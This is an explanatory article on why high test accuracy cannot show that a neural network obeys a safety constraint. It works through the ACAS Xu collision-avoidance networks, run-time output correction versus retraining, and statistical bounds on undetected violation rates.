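# Finite Test Sets and Undetected Safety-Constraint Violations in Neural Networks

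## Safety constraints, test accuracy and corrections

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Engineers usually evaluate the trained network by counting how often it gives the right answer on a separate set of test examples. If the network is going to steer a car or advise a pilot, they may also write down safety rules that it must never break. A network can break a safety rule and still get every test example right, and correcting it to obey the rule may not change its test score at all.

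A network $f$ takes a list of $n$ numbers and returns a list of $m$ numbers. In a classifier, each of the $m$ outputs is a score for one possible answer, and the classifier chooses the answer with the highest score. The network computes its outputs in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights and adds the products. In the networks most relevant to this subject, the neuron then replaces a negative total with zero. This last step, $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, is called the *rectified linear unit*.

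*Test accuracy* is the share of a finite set of labelled inputs on which the top-scored class matches the label. A *safety constraint* has a different logical form:

$$\text{for all } x \text{ in the domain:}\quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

The *input domain* is the set of all inputs the network may receive, which is usually infinite or too large to list. $P$ is a condition on the input, and the *precondition region* is the part of the domain where $P$ holds. $Q$ is a condition on the output. A *violation*, or counterexample, is an input in the precondition region whose output breaks $Q$. A single violation makes the constraint false.

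A safety constraint must hold at every point in a region, but test accuracy is an average over a finite list of test inputs. Even perfect accuracy therefore cannot show that the constraint holds unless the test set covers the region or we know something else about how the network behaves between the test points.

### A perfect score and a broken constraint

Take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two scores, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe". The constraint is that "safe" must always have the higher score. Fix the "safe" score at 1, and let three neurons produce the "unsafe" score:

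$$10{,}000 \cdot \big[\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5002) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5005) + \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5008)\big].$$

This spike is zero up to 0.5002, rises to 3 at 0.5005 and returns to zero by 0.5008. It exceeds 1 between 0.5003 and 0.5007, where the network outputs "unsafe".

Suppose we test the network on 1,000 evenly spaced points, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, all with the label "safe". The spike lies between the test points 0.500 and 0.501, so the network scores 100% even though the constraint is false. Deleting the three neurons makes the constraint true everywhere and leaves the score at 100%.

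The example is contrived because a score has to change very steeply to fit a spike into such a small gap. With only one input, 1,000 points might well be enough if an engineer could show that the scores never change that fast. With five inputs, 1,000 evenly spread points give only about four values per input. Neighbouring test points are then roughly a quarter of the full range apart, and a violation can fit between them without a spike.

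Testing can be conclusive only if the domain is finite and the tests cover all of it. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, apply this to a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance system. They start from the premise that no finite test set can certify correctness over a complete input space. They therefore round every incoming measurement to the nearest point on a fixed grid, run each network on every grid point (53,792 of them for each of the 40 networks that handle turns), and store the right answer wherever the network's answer is wrong. The resulting guarantee covers only the grid points, and a measurement that falls between them gets the answer for the nearest one.

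### ACAS Xu

Much of the research on this problem uses one example, ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe where its networks came from. The system's designers had modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, computed a score for every possible advisory in every situation, and put the scores in a table. Seven quantities define a situation:

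- the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, and its heading relative to one's own aircraft
- the speeds of the two aircraft
- the time until they lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

There are five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is necessary. The other four are weak turns (1.5 degrees per second) and strong turns (3 degrees per second) to the left and right.

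The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. After the designers thinned it by a factor of 180, it still held 600 million numbers for 120 million situations, a little over 2 GB. Julian and colleagues estimated that older aircraft computers could comfortably hold about 120 MB, so they trained a neural network to imitate the table. One large network needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long as a table lookup. They therefore split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the remaining five quantities as inputs and returns five scores. In the version that became the standard benchmark, each has six hidden layers of 50 neurons.

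These networks are an early prototype, so a result about them is not a result about a certified product. They remain a benchmark because they are small enough to analyse and perform a realistic task. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses all 45.

The networks perform well by the usual standards. In 10 million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues measured a near mid-air collision probability of 1.451 in 10,000 for the final networks, against 1.472 in 10,000 for the table they imitate. The networks plausibly did slightly better because their outputs vary smoothly between situations, while the table jumps from one grid point to the next. They acknowledge that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state. Ten million encounters are far more than 1,000 test points, but the measured probability is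 still an average over a finite set of encounters.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists ten safety constraints for these networks, which later work cites by number. In the original networks, the lowest score marks the preferred advisory. But from here on, the highest score marks it, as in most classifiers, and each constraint is worded to match.

*Property 2* covers a distant and much slower intruder, one at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second while one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. In that region, the clear-of-conflict advisory must never have the lowest of the five scores. The constraint applies to the 36 networks for which the previous advisory was a turn.

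*Property 8* applies to a single network, the one used when the previous advisory was "weak left" and the aircraft are 100 seconds from losing vertical separation. Its precondition covers intruders behind and to the right, on a nearly parallel course, with both aircraft flying at 600 to 1,200 feet per second. In these cases, the network's top-scored advisory must be "clear of conflict" or "weak left."

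Katz and colleagues found violations of both property 2 and property 8, but the two constraints relate differently to test accuracy. Property 8 restricts which advisory ranks first. If a test point landed on a violation of property 8 and its label obeyed the constraint, the network's output would count as an error. Property 2 restricts which advisory ranks last, which accuracy ignores. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a score of 100 for clear of conflict and scores of 900, 300, 140 and 500 for the four turns. If the correct advisory is the turn with 900, the network is accurate at this input but violates property 2. More test points would not help, because accuracy would count the output as correct even at a point that violates the property in this way.

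Which advisory ranks last can matter even though the aircraft follows the one ranked first. Because sensors are imperfect, ACAS Xu averages each advisory's scores over several situations the aircraft might be in, weighted by their probability, and picks the advisory with the best average. A badly wrong score in one situation can therefore change which advisory it picks. However, people can write a constraint that is stricter than safety requires, and Katz and colleagues report that the violations of property 2 later turned out to be acceptable behaviour.

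A network can also satisfy the safety constraints and still be inaccurate. Property 3 forbids "clear of conflict" as the top advisory when an intruder is straight ahead and closing, but it doesn't specify which turn to make. A network that always chose the worse turn would still satisfy property 3.

### Three kinds of correction

A *safety correction* is any change meant to make a trained network obey a constraint.

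*Retraining* runs the training procedure again, for instance with known violations added to the examples or with a penalty for breaking the constraint. It can change the network's behaviour anywhere in the domain, so Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that it may introduce new failures. Repeated rounds of training and checking are also not guaranteed to produce a network that passes.

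*Editing the weights* is more targeted, because an algorithm finds and changes the weights most closely tied to the bad behaviour. Some methods instead attach a small patch to the network, which *PRUNE* (2025) counts as a separate category, though these methods also aim to make a targeted change. Leino and colleagues caution that edits can damage accuracy on inputs that the constraint does not cover. Local changes can still be worthwhile. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed new obstacles in the way of controllers on four benchmark tasks, and changed each controller and its safety proof only near the obstacle. Their method restored safety in every case but reduced the controller's reward by an average of 16.2%. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases and took about 17 times as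 long when it succeeded.

*Changing outputs at run time* does not change the network's weights. Extra code checks each output before anything acts on it and replaces it if it breaks a constraint. The method of Leino and colleagues reorders the scores, keeping the top answer in place whenever the constraint allows. In their example, it raises the score for "clear of conflict" from 100 to 300, lowers the scores for two of the turns, and leaves the winning turn at 900. Property 2 then holds at that input and the advisory is unchanged, so the correction cannot affect test accuracy. The check adds less than a millisecond per input. Lv and colleagues note that such interventions can still become burdensome when a system meets the same obstacle repeatedly.

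### Violation rates, verifiers and closed loops

Once a constraint is known to be false, the natural follow-up is *how* false. The *violation rate* is the share of a stated region on which the network breaks the constraint. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, take the precondition region as the base:

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{size of the set where } P(x) \text{ holds and } Q(f(x)) \text{ fails}}{\text{size of the set where } P(x) \text{ holds}}.$$

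For the spike network above, this is 0.04%. A small network that Marzari and colleagues use as an illustration breaks its constraint on 8,951 of 10,201 grid points, or 87.7%. A yes-or-no verdict is the same for both networks, so it is useless for choosing between them.

"Violation rate" can also mean the probability of a violation under a stated distribution of inputs. The two numbers are equal if inputs are uniformly distributed over the region. Encounters between aircraft are not, so a violation rate means little without the region or distribution used to calculate it.

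Search and formal verification look for violations more directly than random testing does. *Search*, or falsification, uses optimisation, guided mutation of inputs, or simulation. Finding a violation refutes the constraint, but failing to find one does not prove that the constraint holds. *Formal verification* seeks either a mathematical proof that the constraint holds on a whole region or a counterexample to it. A verifier is *sound* if it never calls a false constraint proved. It is *complete* if it always reaches a proof or a counterexample when given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Completeness can require a lot of computation, and a complete verifier may need more time than is available in practice.

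Everything so far concerns one input and one output. In flight, each advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes the network's next input. A network and the system it steers form a *closed loop* when the system's next state depends on the network's last output. Safety in the loop is a different property from satisfying the constraint at each input. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car going too fast to stop before an obstacle. The car's current state counts as safe because it has not hit anything yet, but no available action will keep it safe. The mistake happened several steps earlier, so a correction that only blocks the final bad action comes too late.

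The loop can also tolerate a network's errors. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues studied 50 networks for a related system for small drones. The networks chose the same advisory as the table in 94.4% of its states, and in some regions a small change of input could produce a wrong advisory. Under certain assumptions about how the aircraft move, the researchers traced every course an encounter could take and found none that ended in a collision.

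## The ACAS Xu experiment: corrected networks with unchanged accuracy

Leino and colleagues applied their run-time correction to all 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 of which earlier work had reported as unsafe. On a test set of 5,000 points per network, accuracy was 100% both before and after the correction.

### How the correction layer works

The correction is an extra layer at the end of the network that takes the input and the network's five scores and returns five scores. It doesn't use the network's weights, so its running time does not depend on the network's size. On ACAS Xu it takes only about 0.26 milliseconds per input, but this makes each prediction up to eight times slower.

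The layer can enforce only rules about the order of the scores, such as "clear of conflict must not rank last". Nine of the ten ACAS Xu constraints have this form, but property 1 limits the size of the clear-of-conflict score. Leino and colleagues left it out because rescaling all the scores doesn't change any advisory, so the meaning of a fixed limit is unclear.

For each input, the layer works as follows:

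1. It checks which constraints have preconditions that the input satisfies. If the scores already obey all of these constraints, it returns them unchanged.
2. Otherwise, it lists the alternative ways to obey them. Each alternative is a set of demands of the form "this score must be below that one". Alternatives that let the network's top class stay on top go to the front of the list.
3. It takes the first alternative that is possible. To check this, it treats each demand as an arrow from the higher score to the lower one. A loop of arrows would require a score to be lower than itself, so the layer skips any alternative with a loop. If they all have loops, it returns no scores.
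4. It ranks the classes in an order that respects the arrows, with the old top class first if no arrow points to it. It then sorts the original scores and gives the highest to the first-ranked class, the next highest to the second, and so on.

Take the earlier example of [100, 900, 300, 140, 500], which violates property 2 because clear of conflict ranks last. There are four alternatives, because clear of conflict could outrank any one of the four turns. Suppose the layer picks "weak right must be below clear of conflict". No arrow points to weak left, the top class, so weak left stays first. One possible ranking then gives this result:

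| Advisory | Original score | New rank | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 100 | 3 | 300 |
| Weak left | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| Weak right | 300 | 4 | 140 |
| Strong left | 140 | 5 | 100 |
| Strong right | 500 | 2 | 500 |

The corrected output is [300, 900, 140, 100, 500]. It contains the same five numbers in a different order.

Swapping the 100 and the 140 would also have satisfied property 2 and changed the scores less. The layer stops at the first workable alternative, so it does not always make the smallest change. This could matter once ACAS Xu averages the scores. Suppose a second, equally likely situation has the scores [800, 100, 50, 40, 30]. Before the correction, weak left has the best average, with 500 against 450 for clear of conflict. After the correction, clear of conflict has the best average, with 550. The aircraft therefore gets a different advisory, even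 though the top class in each situation is the same as before. Test accuracy would not change, because it depends on the top class in each situation separately.

### The two guarantees

Let $\Phi(x, y)$ mean that the scores $y$ obey every constraint that applies at the input $x$, and let $f^{\Phi}$ be the network with the layer attached. The safety guarantee is

$$\text{for all } x:\quad \big(\exists y:\ \Phi(x, y)\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \Phi\big(x, f^{\Phi}(x)\big).$$

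If the constraints allow at least one ordering of the scores at an input, the corrected network returns an allowed ordering. The nine ACAS Xu constraints allow at least one at every input, so the correction layer always returns an answer. The proof follows the steps of the procedure and holds for any weights, so the layer can remove violations that nobody has found.

The second guarantee concerns accuracy. Write $F(x)$ and $F^{\Phi}(x)$ for the top classes of the original and corrected networks, and $F^{*}(x)$ for the correct class. The theorem assumes that the correct class is always compatible with the constraints:

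$$\text{for all } x \text{ there is a } y \text{ with } \Phi(x, y) \text{ and top class } F^{*}(x).$$

It then follows that

$$\text{for all } x:\quad F(x) = F^{*}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; F^{\Phi}(x) = F^{*}(x).$$

If the original network is right at $x$, then by assumption some allowed ordering has the correct class on top. The layer keeps the network's top class whenever such an ordering exists, so the corrected network is also right at $x$. The layer can therefore fix wrong answers, but it never makes a right answer wrong, whatever the distribution of inputs.

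In a test, though, the label defines the "correct" class. If a label is itself a forbidden advisory, the assumption fails for that input. The layer then enforces the safety constraint, and accuracy falls. This could easily have happened in the ACAS Xu experiment because of where its labels came from.

### The test set and the results

The data used to train the ACAS Xu networks are not public, so Leino and colleagues used a test set that Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2020) had built for *ART*, their method of training networks to obey constraints. For each of the 45 networks, Lin and colleagues drew 5,000 test points uniformly from the range of possible inputs, plus 10,000 points for training. They had no independent labels for these points, so they labeled each one with the original network's top class.

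Every original network thus scores 100% on its own test set by definition, however serious its faults. Lin and colleagues recognised the problem. They described test sets from the unsafe networks as "unauthentic" because the points might include unsafe ones, and they relied on the nine networks reported as safe to measure what their method cost in accuracy. Leino and colleagues give results for both groups:

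| Networks | Version | Number safe | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 reported unsafe | Original | 0 | 100.0% |
| | Retrained with ART | 36 | 94.4% |
| | With correction layer | 36 | 100.0% |
| 9 reported safe | Original | 9 | 100.0% |
| | Retrained with ART | 9 | 94.3% |
| | With correction layer | 9 | 100.0% |

The split into 36 unsafe and 9 safe networks is probably slightly wrong. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) lists 35 unsafe networks: 34 that break property 2, one of which also breaks property 8, and another that breaks property 7. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the verifier used for the earlier count had a rounding bug that produced false counterexamples on two safe networks, which may explain part of the difference. That verifier also timed out on property 7, so the network that breaks it was probably counted among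 the nine safe ones.

### Property 8 and the missing test points

The accuracy theorem did not guarantee the 100% score of the corrected networks. At any violation of property 8, the label is a forbidden advisory and the theorem's assumption fails. The score therefore carries some information about the test set:

1. At a violation, the original network's top advisory is neither "clear of conflict" nor "weak left", the two that property 8 allows.
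2. To correct the violation, the layer must put a different class on top.
3. The label is the original network's forbidden advisory, so the corrected network's answer counts as an error.
4. The original score was 100%, so no improvement at another point could offset that error.
5. Accuracy did not fall. Hence none of the 5,000 test points was a violation of property 8.

Random sampling had missed the violations, which Katz and colleagues had already shown to exist. Uniform sampling over the full range of inputs puts only about five of the 5,000 points in property 8's precondition region, which makes the miss less surprising.

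The inference holds only if the score is exactly 100%. The table rounds to one decimal place, and the 36 networks have 180,000 test points in total, so a score shown as 100.0% could include almost 90 errors. But Leino and colleagues state that accuracy was unchanged and that no test point violated a constraint of this kind.

The same reasoning applies to property 7, which forbids strong turns in the network used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are 100 seconds from losing vertical separation. Leino and colleagues wrote that safety and accuracy clearly did not conflict on the nine networks reported as safe. If this network was one of the nine, safety and accuracy did conflict on it, and the test set did not reveal it. Property 7's precondition covers practically every position, heading and speed the network can receive, so all 5,000 points were relevant to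 the constraint, yet none was a violation.

These missed violations are in the original networks. The corrected networks don't violate any of the nine constraints on any input, because the layer checks each input as it arrives, whether or not anyone has tested a similar one. The proof establishes their safety, and the test result adds no further evidence for it.

### Three causes of an unchanged score

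An accuracy score can fail to register a safety correction for three different reasons:

- *Unsampled violations.* The network breaks the constraint only at inputs outside the test set.
- *An unchanged top class.* The correction reorders the lower scores, which accuracy ignores.
- *Labels from the faulty network.* The test treats the network's own mistakes as correct answers.

The test labels came from the faulty network, so the score starts at 100% and no correction can raise it. A correction would lower the score if it changed the top class at a test point. For property 8, the score stayed at 100% because the test set contained no violations of that property. For property 2, the layer can always correct a violation without changing the top class, so the score would have stayed at 100% even if every test point had been a violation. We therefore can't tell from the score whether the test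 set contained any violations of property 2.

Leino and colleagues ran two other experiments that help separate these causes. One used a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Each of its 500 constraints requires the network to give the same answer for every input within a small distance of a particular input. The original network satisfied 328 of them. With the layer attached, it satisfied all 500, and accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

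Leino and colleagues report that none of the test points violated the constraints, which explains why correction left accuracy unchanged. The equal scores alone do not prove this, because with independent labels some corrections could fix errors while others introduced them. Two other explanations can be ruled out. The task has only two possible answers, "collision" and "no collision", so correcting a violation must change the top class. The labels also did not come from the faulty network, since it would then have agreed with all of them, and it disagreed with a few.

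The other experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small images in 100 classes, which form 20 groups of five related classes. Leino and colleagues required the network's five highest-scoring classes to come from the same group. If the network ranks one kind of tree first, for example, the other four kinds of tree must come next. The original network broke this rule on about 98% of its inputs. The layer removed every violation, and accuracy did not fall.

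The network broke its rule at almost every input, so sampling cannot explain the unchanged accuracy. The labels cannot explain it either, because they came with the collection and not from the faulty network. Accuracy was unchanged because the rule takes the top class as given and restricts only the four places below it. Accuracy alone therefore could not distinguish this network from the collision network, which broke its rules at none of its test points.

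The original and corrected ACAS Xu networks rank the same advisory first at all 5,000 test points, because no test point required a change of top class. They would therefore have equal accuracy under any set of labels, including perfect ones. Accuracy could distinguish them only if the test set included points where their top classes differ.

Adding such points while keeping the labelling method would make test accuracy favour the faulty network. If ten of the 5,000 points were violations of property 8, the faulty network would still score 100% and the corrected one would score 99.8%. Labels from the original lookup table could reverse the order if the table obeys property 8 at those points. Even then, the corrected network might not get all ten right, because property 8 allows two advisories and the layer guarantees only that the network outputs one of them.

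### Why ART scored lower

ART changes the weights, so it can change the network's behaviour at any input. During training, it computes a penalty for each constraint over a whole region of inputs. To do this, it computes lower and upper bounds on every neuron's value, carries them through to the output scores, and measures the worst violation the bounds allow. It then adjusts the weights to reduce this penalty along with the ordinary training error. A penalty of zero proves that the constraint holds throughout the region.

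Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that decides whether a car should report or ignore an object. The constraint forbids ignoring an object in front that is stationary or approaching. At one such input, the network violates the constraint by scoring 1.5 for "report" and 5.25 for "ignore". Over the whole precondition region, the bounds are −4.25 to 6.25 for "report" and 0.125 to 7.625 for "ignore", so the score for "ignore" can exceed the score for "report" by at most 11.875.

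Such bounds are often too pessimistic because they combine extreme values that never occur together, so ART splits the region into smaller pieces and computes tighter bounds on each. Halving the toy region along both inputs lowers the computed worst case to 9.125 before any change to the weights. The penalty reached zero after 11 rounds of training and splitting, with the region in 76 pieces.

On the collision-detection task, ART could guarantee only 481 of the 500 constraints, with an accuracy of 96.8%. On ACAS Xu, it succeeded for all the networks, taking an average of 69 seconds each.

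Leino and colleagues appear to understate ART's accuracy on ACAS Xu. They give 94.4% for the 36 unsafe networks and 94.3% for the nine safe ones, but Lin and colleagues report means of 96.10% and 96.25%. The lower figures match the 94.45% and 94.29% that Lin and colleagues report for a version of ART that does not split the regions. That version did not make every network safe, so the comparison seems to pair its accuracy with the full method's safety results. With the full method's accuracy, the gap between ART and the correction layer is about four percentage points rather than almost six.

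ART's accuracy score measures how often the retrained network agrees with the original, not how often it is correct. An accuracy of 96.10% means that the two networks disagreed at about 195 of the 5,000 points. The original unsafe networks were already known to be faulty, and if ART corrected a mistake at one of those points, the correction lowered its score.

However, ART did not lose this accuracy by removing violations from the test set. If the original network's top advisory had broken a constraint at any test point, the correction layer would have had to change it and would have lost accuracy too, but it lost none. All of ART's disagreements with the original therefore occurred where the original's top advisory was permissible. The nine networks reported as safe support this conclusion, since they lost almost as much accuracy with little or nothing to correct. The likely cause is retraining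 itself, which shifts advisories in places unrelated to the violations. It is unknown whether the new advisories are worse, since nobody compared the two sets with the lookup table at the test points where they differ.

*Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* measures agreement with the original network more carefully and calls it "fidelity" instead of accuracy. Its test sets contain 10,000 points from each constraint's precondition region and leave out any point where the original network breaks the constraint, so fixing a known violation doesn't lower the corrected network's score. The corrected networks agreed with the originals on 97.51% of these points on average, and on 91.67% in the worst case.

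*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) also leaves out violations, but it compares the networks on a large grid and measures how much the scores have changed, so it can detect changes that don't alter the top class. In the worked example above, the layer changes the five scores by an average of 80 without changing the advisory. The comparison would still exclude that input, because the original network violates property 2 there. Both tests measure how well a correction preserves behaviour that was already acceptable, so an uncorrected network with all its violations would get a perfect score on either.

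## What passing random tests shows

The 5,000 test points for property 8's network included no violations, although violations exist. Whether that was bad luck depends on how often a sample of this size would miss them.

### The chance of missing every violation

Suppose each test input is drawn independently at random and triggers a violation with probability $p$. A single test finds no violation with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ tests find none with probability $(1-p)^n$.

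The spike network described earlier breaks its constraint on an interval 0.0004 wide, so $p = 0.0004$. A thousand random points would all miss that interval with probability $0.9996^{1000}$, or about 67%. The thousand evenly spaced points in the original example would miss it every time the engineer repeated the test.

To find how many tests give a 95% chance of at least one hit, set $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 and solve for $n$:

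$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. The spike network needs 7,488 random points. Other values are:

| Violation probability | Tests for a 95% chance of a hit | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
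| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more tests, whereas testing for a violation that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many.

### Upper bounds on the violation probability

A tester who has seen no failures in $n$ tests can use the same equation to bound $p$. The 95% upper bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$, which is 0.06% for 5,000 tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the $3/n$ rule to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 patients without complications.

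The 95% means that if the violation probability were above the bound, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that this particular network has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because the 95% describes the method. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certificates for AI regulation, notes that such a bound, unlike a formal proof, always leaves some chance that the true failure rate exceeds the certified limit. The bound also never reaches zero, so a network could fall below it and still violate the constraint on some inputs.

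A single failure settles that the constraint is false, but a tester may still want to know how common violations are. The *Clopper–Pearson* bound handles this case. After $k$ failures in $n$ tests, the 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

With $k = 0$, this reduces to $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For 5,000 tests it gives:

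| Failures | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 0.20% | 0.34% |

These are one-sided bounds. The two-sided version also gives a lower limit and splits the 5% between the two ends, so its upper limit after no failures is about $3.7/n$.

*CORE-RL* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson to certify learned controllers because common approximations are unreliable when failures are very rare. When a test finds no failures, the usual textbook approximation gives an interval of zero width, which would mean that failure is impossible. *Bounding the Black Box* uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid but looser. After 5,000 clean tests, it gives an upper bound of 1.7% on the failure rate, about 29 times the Clopper–Pearson bound. A developer who relied on it might reject a network that was safe enough.

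### Property 8 in numbers

The appendix to the paper by Katz and colleagues gives the range of each input for each constraint. The ranges for property 7 are so wide that they can reasonably stand for the whole input domain. Property 8 covers the following part of it:

| Input | Whole range | Property 8 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (feet) | 0 to 60,760 | 0 to 60,760 | 1 |
| Bearing of intruder (radians) | −π to π | −π to −0.75π | 0.125 |
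| Relative heading of intruder (radians) | −π to π | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.032 |
| Own speed (feet per second) | 100 to 1,200 | 600 to 1,200 | 0.545 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 0 to 1,200 | 600 to 1,200 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the shares gives 0.109%, so about 5.4 of 5,000 uniformly drawn points should fall in the precondition region. If the network broke the constraint on 10% of that region, each point would have a 0.0109% chance of hitting a violation, and there would be a 58% chance that all 5,000 missed. If it broke the constraint on 1% of the region, the chance that all missed would be 95%. The test was therefore quite likely to miss the violations unless they filled a large part of the region.

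The clean result is also poor evidence that a correction worked. A network that violates the property on 1% of the region passes 95% of the time, compared with 100% for a perfectly corrected network. If the two were equally likely before the test, the probability of having the faulty one is still 48.6% after a pass. The upper bound on violations is just as weak. It is 0.06% of the whole domain, which equals 55% of property 8's region, so the result is compatible with violations across half of that region.

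*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a similar calculation for tests in which people try to provoke harmful outputs from AI models. A clean result on 520 prompts barely distinguishes a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate, since it is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. But Kaur also argues that clean results are useful for ruling out common failures, since 299 prompts without a harmful output are enough to exclude a rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence.

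For some other constraints, a uniform sample of the whole domain is even less informative:

| Constraint | Share of domain | Expected points in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Property 7 | 100% | 5,000 |
| Property 8 | 0.11% | 5.4 |
| Property 2 | 0.02% | 1.0 |
| Property 3 | 0.0000025% | 0.0001 |

Some of the most dangerous situations take up almost none of the input domain. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead, less than 1,800 feet away and closing fast. A tester would need about 40 million uniformly random points to expect one in that region. Property 4 applies only when the intruder's relative heading is exactly zero, which a continuous uniform draw has no chance of producing.

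Testers can fix this by drawing the test points from the precondition region, which is easy when the constraint states the region as a list of ranges. If 299 points in property 8's region all pass, the upper bound on violations is 1% of the region. A tester who sampled the whole domain would need about 276,000 points to get 299 in that region.

### What the bound assumes

The formula $(1-p)^n$ requires independent tests, but successive inputs during one simulated encounter are not independent, because each situation develops from the one before. *CORE-RL* therefore counts each whole episode as one test. If 1,000 independent encounters of 100 steps each pass without a failure, the bound is 3 in 1,000 per encounter, even though the network has processed 100,000 inputs.

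The tests must also come from the distribution of inputs that the network will receive in use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures will measure an average accuracy of 94%, while one who reverses the mix will measure 86%. In Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, the accuracy in use would be about 90.7%. Both testers could get this figure by weighting their cat and dog results to match that ratio, but weighting cannot make up for a kind of input that is missing from the test set.

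Real encounters are not uniformly distributed, so a bound from uniform sampling needs adjusting before it applies to flight. If no set of situations is more than $c$ times as likely in flight as in the test, the bound for flight is $3c/n$. With $c = 100$, the 0.06% bound from 5,000 tests with no violations becomes 6%.

The uniform sample missed the violation of Property 8, although Katz and colleagues mention that earlier simulations had already revealed the discrepancy behind it. The simulations may have covered the relevant situations more often than uniform sampling does, or they may just have tried many more inputs.

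Finally, the network must not depend on the test points. Suppose an engineer finds ten failures in 5,000 tests, corrects the network and runs the same tests again without a failure. The second run does not justify lowering the upper bound from 0.34% to 0.06%, because the correction might only store the right answers for those ten exact inputs. Ten isolated points have zero probability under a continuous distribution, so the violation probability would then be the same as before.

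Using a test set to choose between corrections causes a milder form of the problem. Suppose an engineer tries 20 corrections, and each still violates the constraint on a random input with probability 1 in 1,000, in a different part of the domain. Each has a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 random tests, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. If the engineer fixes the list of candidates in advance, raising the number of tests to 5,989 brings that chance down to 5% or less. If each correction depends on the results of the last test, the simplest solution is to draw new test points every time.

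Littlewood and Strigini (1993) raise the same concern about ordinary software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure. The ACAS Xu experiment avoided this kind of reuse because Lin and colleagues trained their networks on a separate set of points, and the correction layer of Leino and colleagues follows fixed rules that do not depend on any test data.

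### Testing for very high reliability

Safety-critical systems often need failure rates far below 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini write that the most frequently quoted requirement is the one for civil aircraft, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They do not consider this excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

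Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to measure such a rate by running the system. Their example has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. The expected time until the first failure is:

| Copies running at once | Expected time |
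|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. To support the requirement with 95% confidence, the system would have to run without failure for about three times as long.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure is

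$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should therefore give even odds that the system will last another 1,000. Even odds of lasting a billion hours require a billion hours without failure. An observer can reach high confidence sooner only by starting with strong evidence from elsewhere. To give even odds of lasting a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the observer must essentially have believed those odds before the test began.

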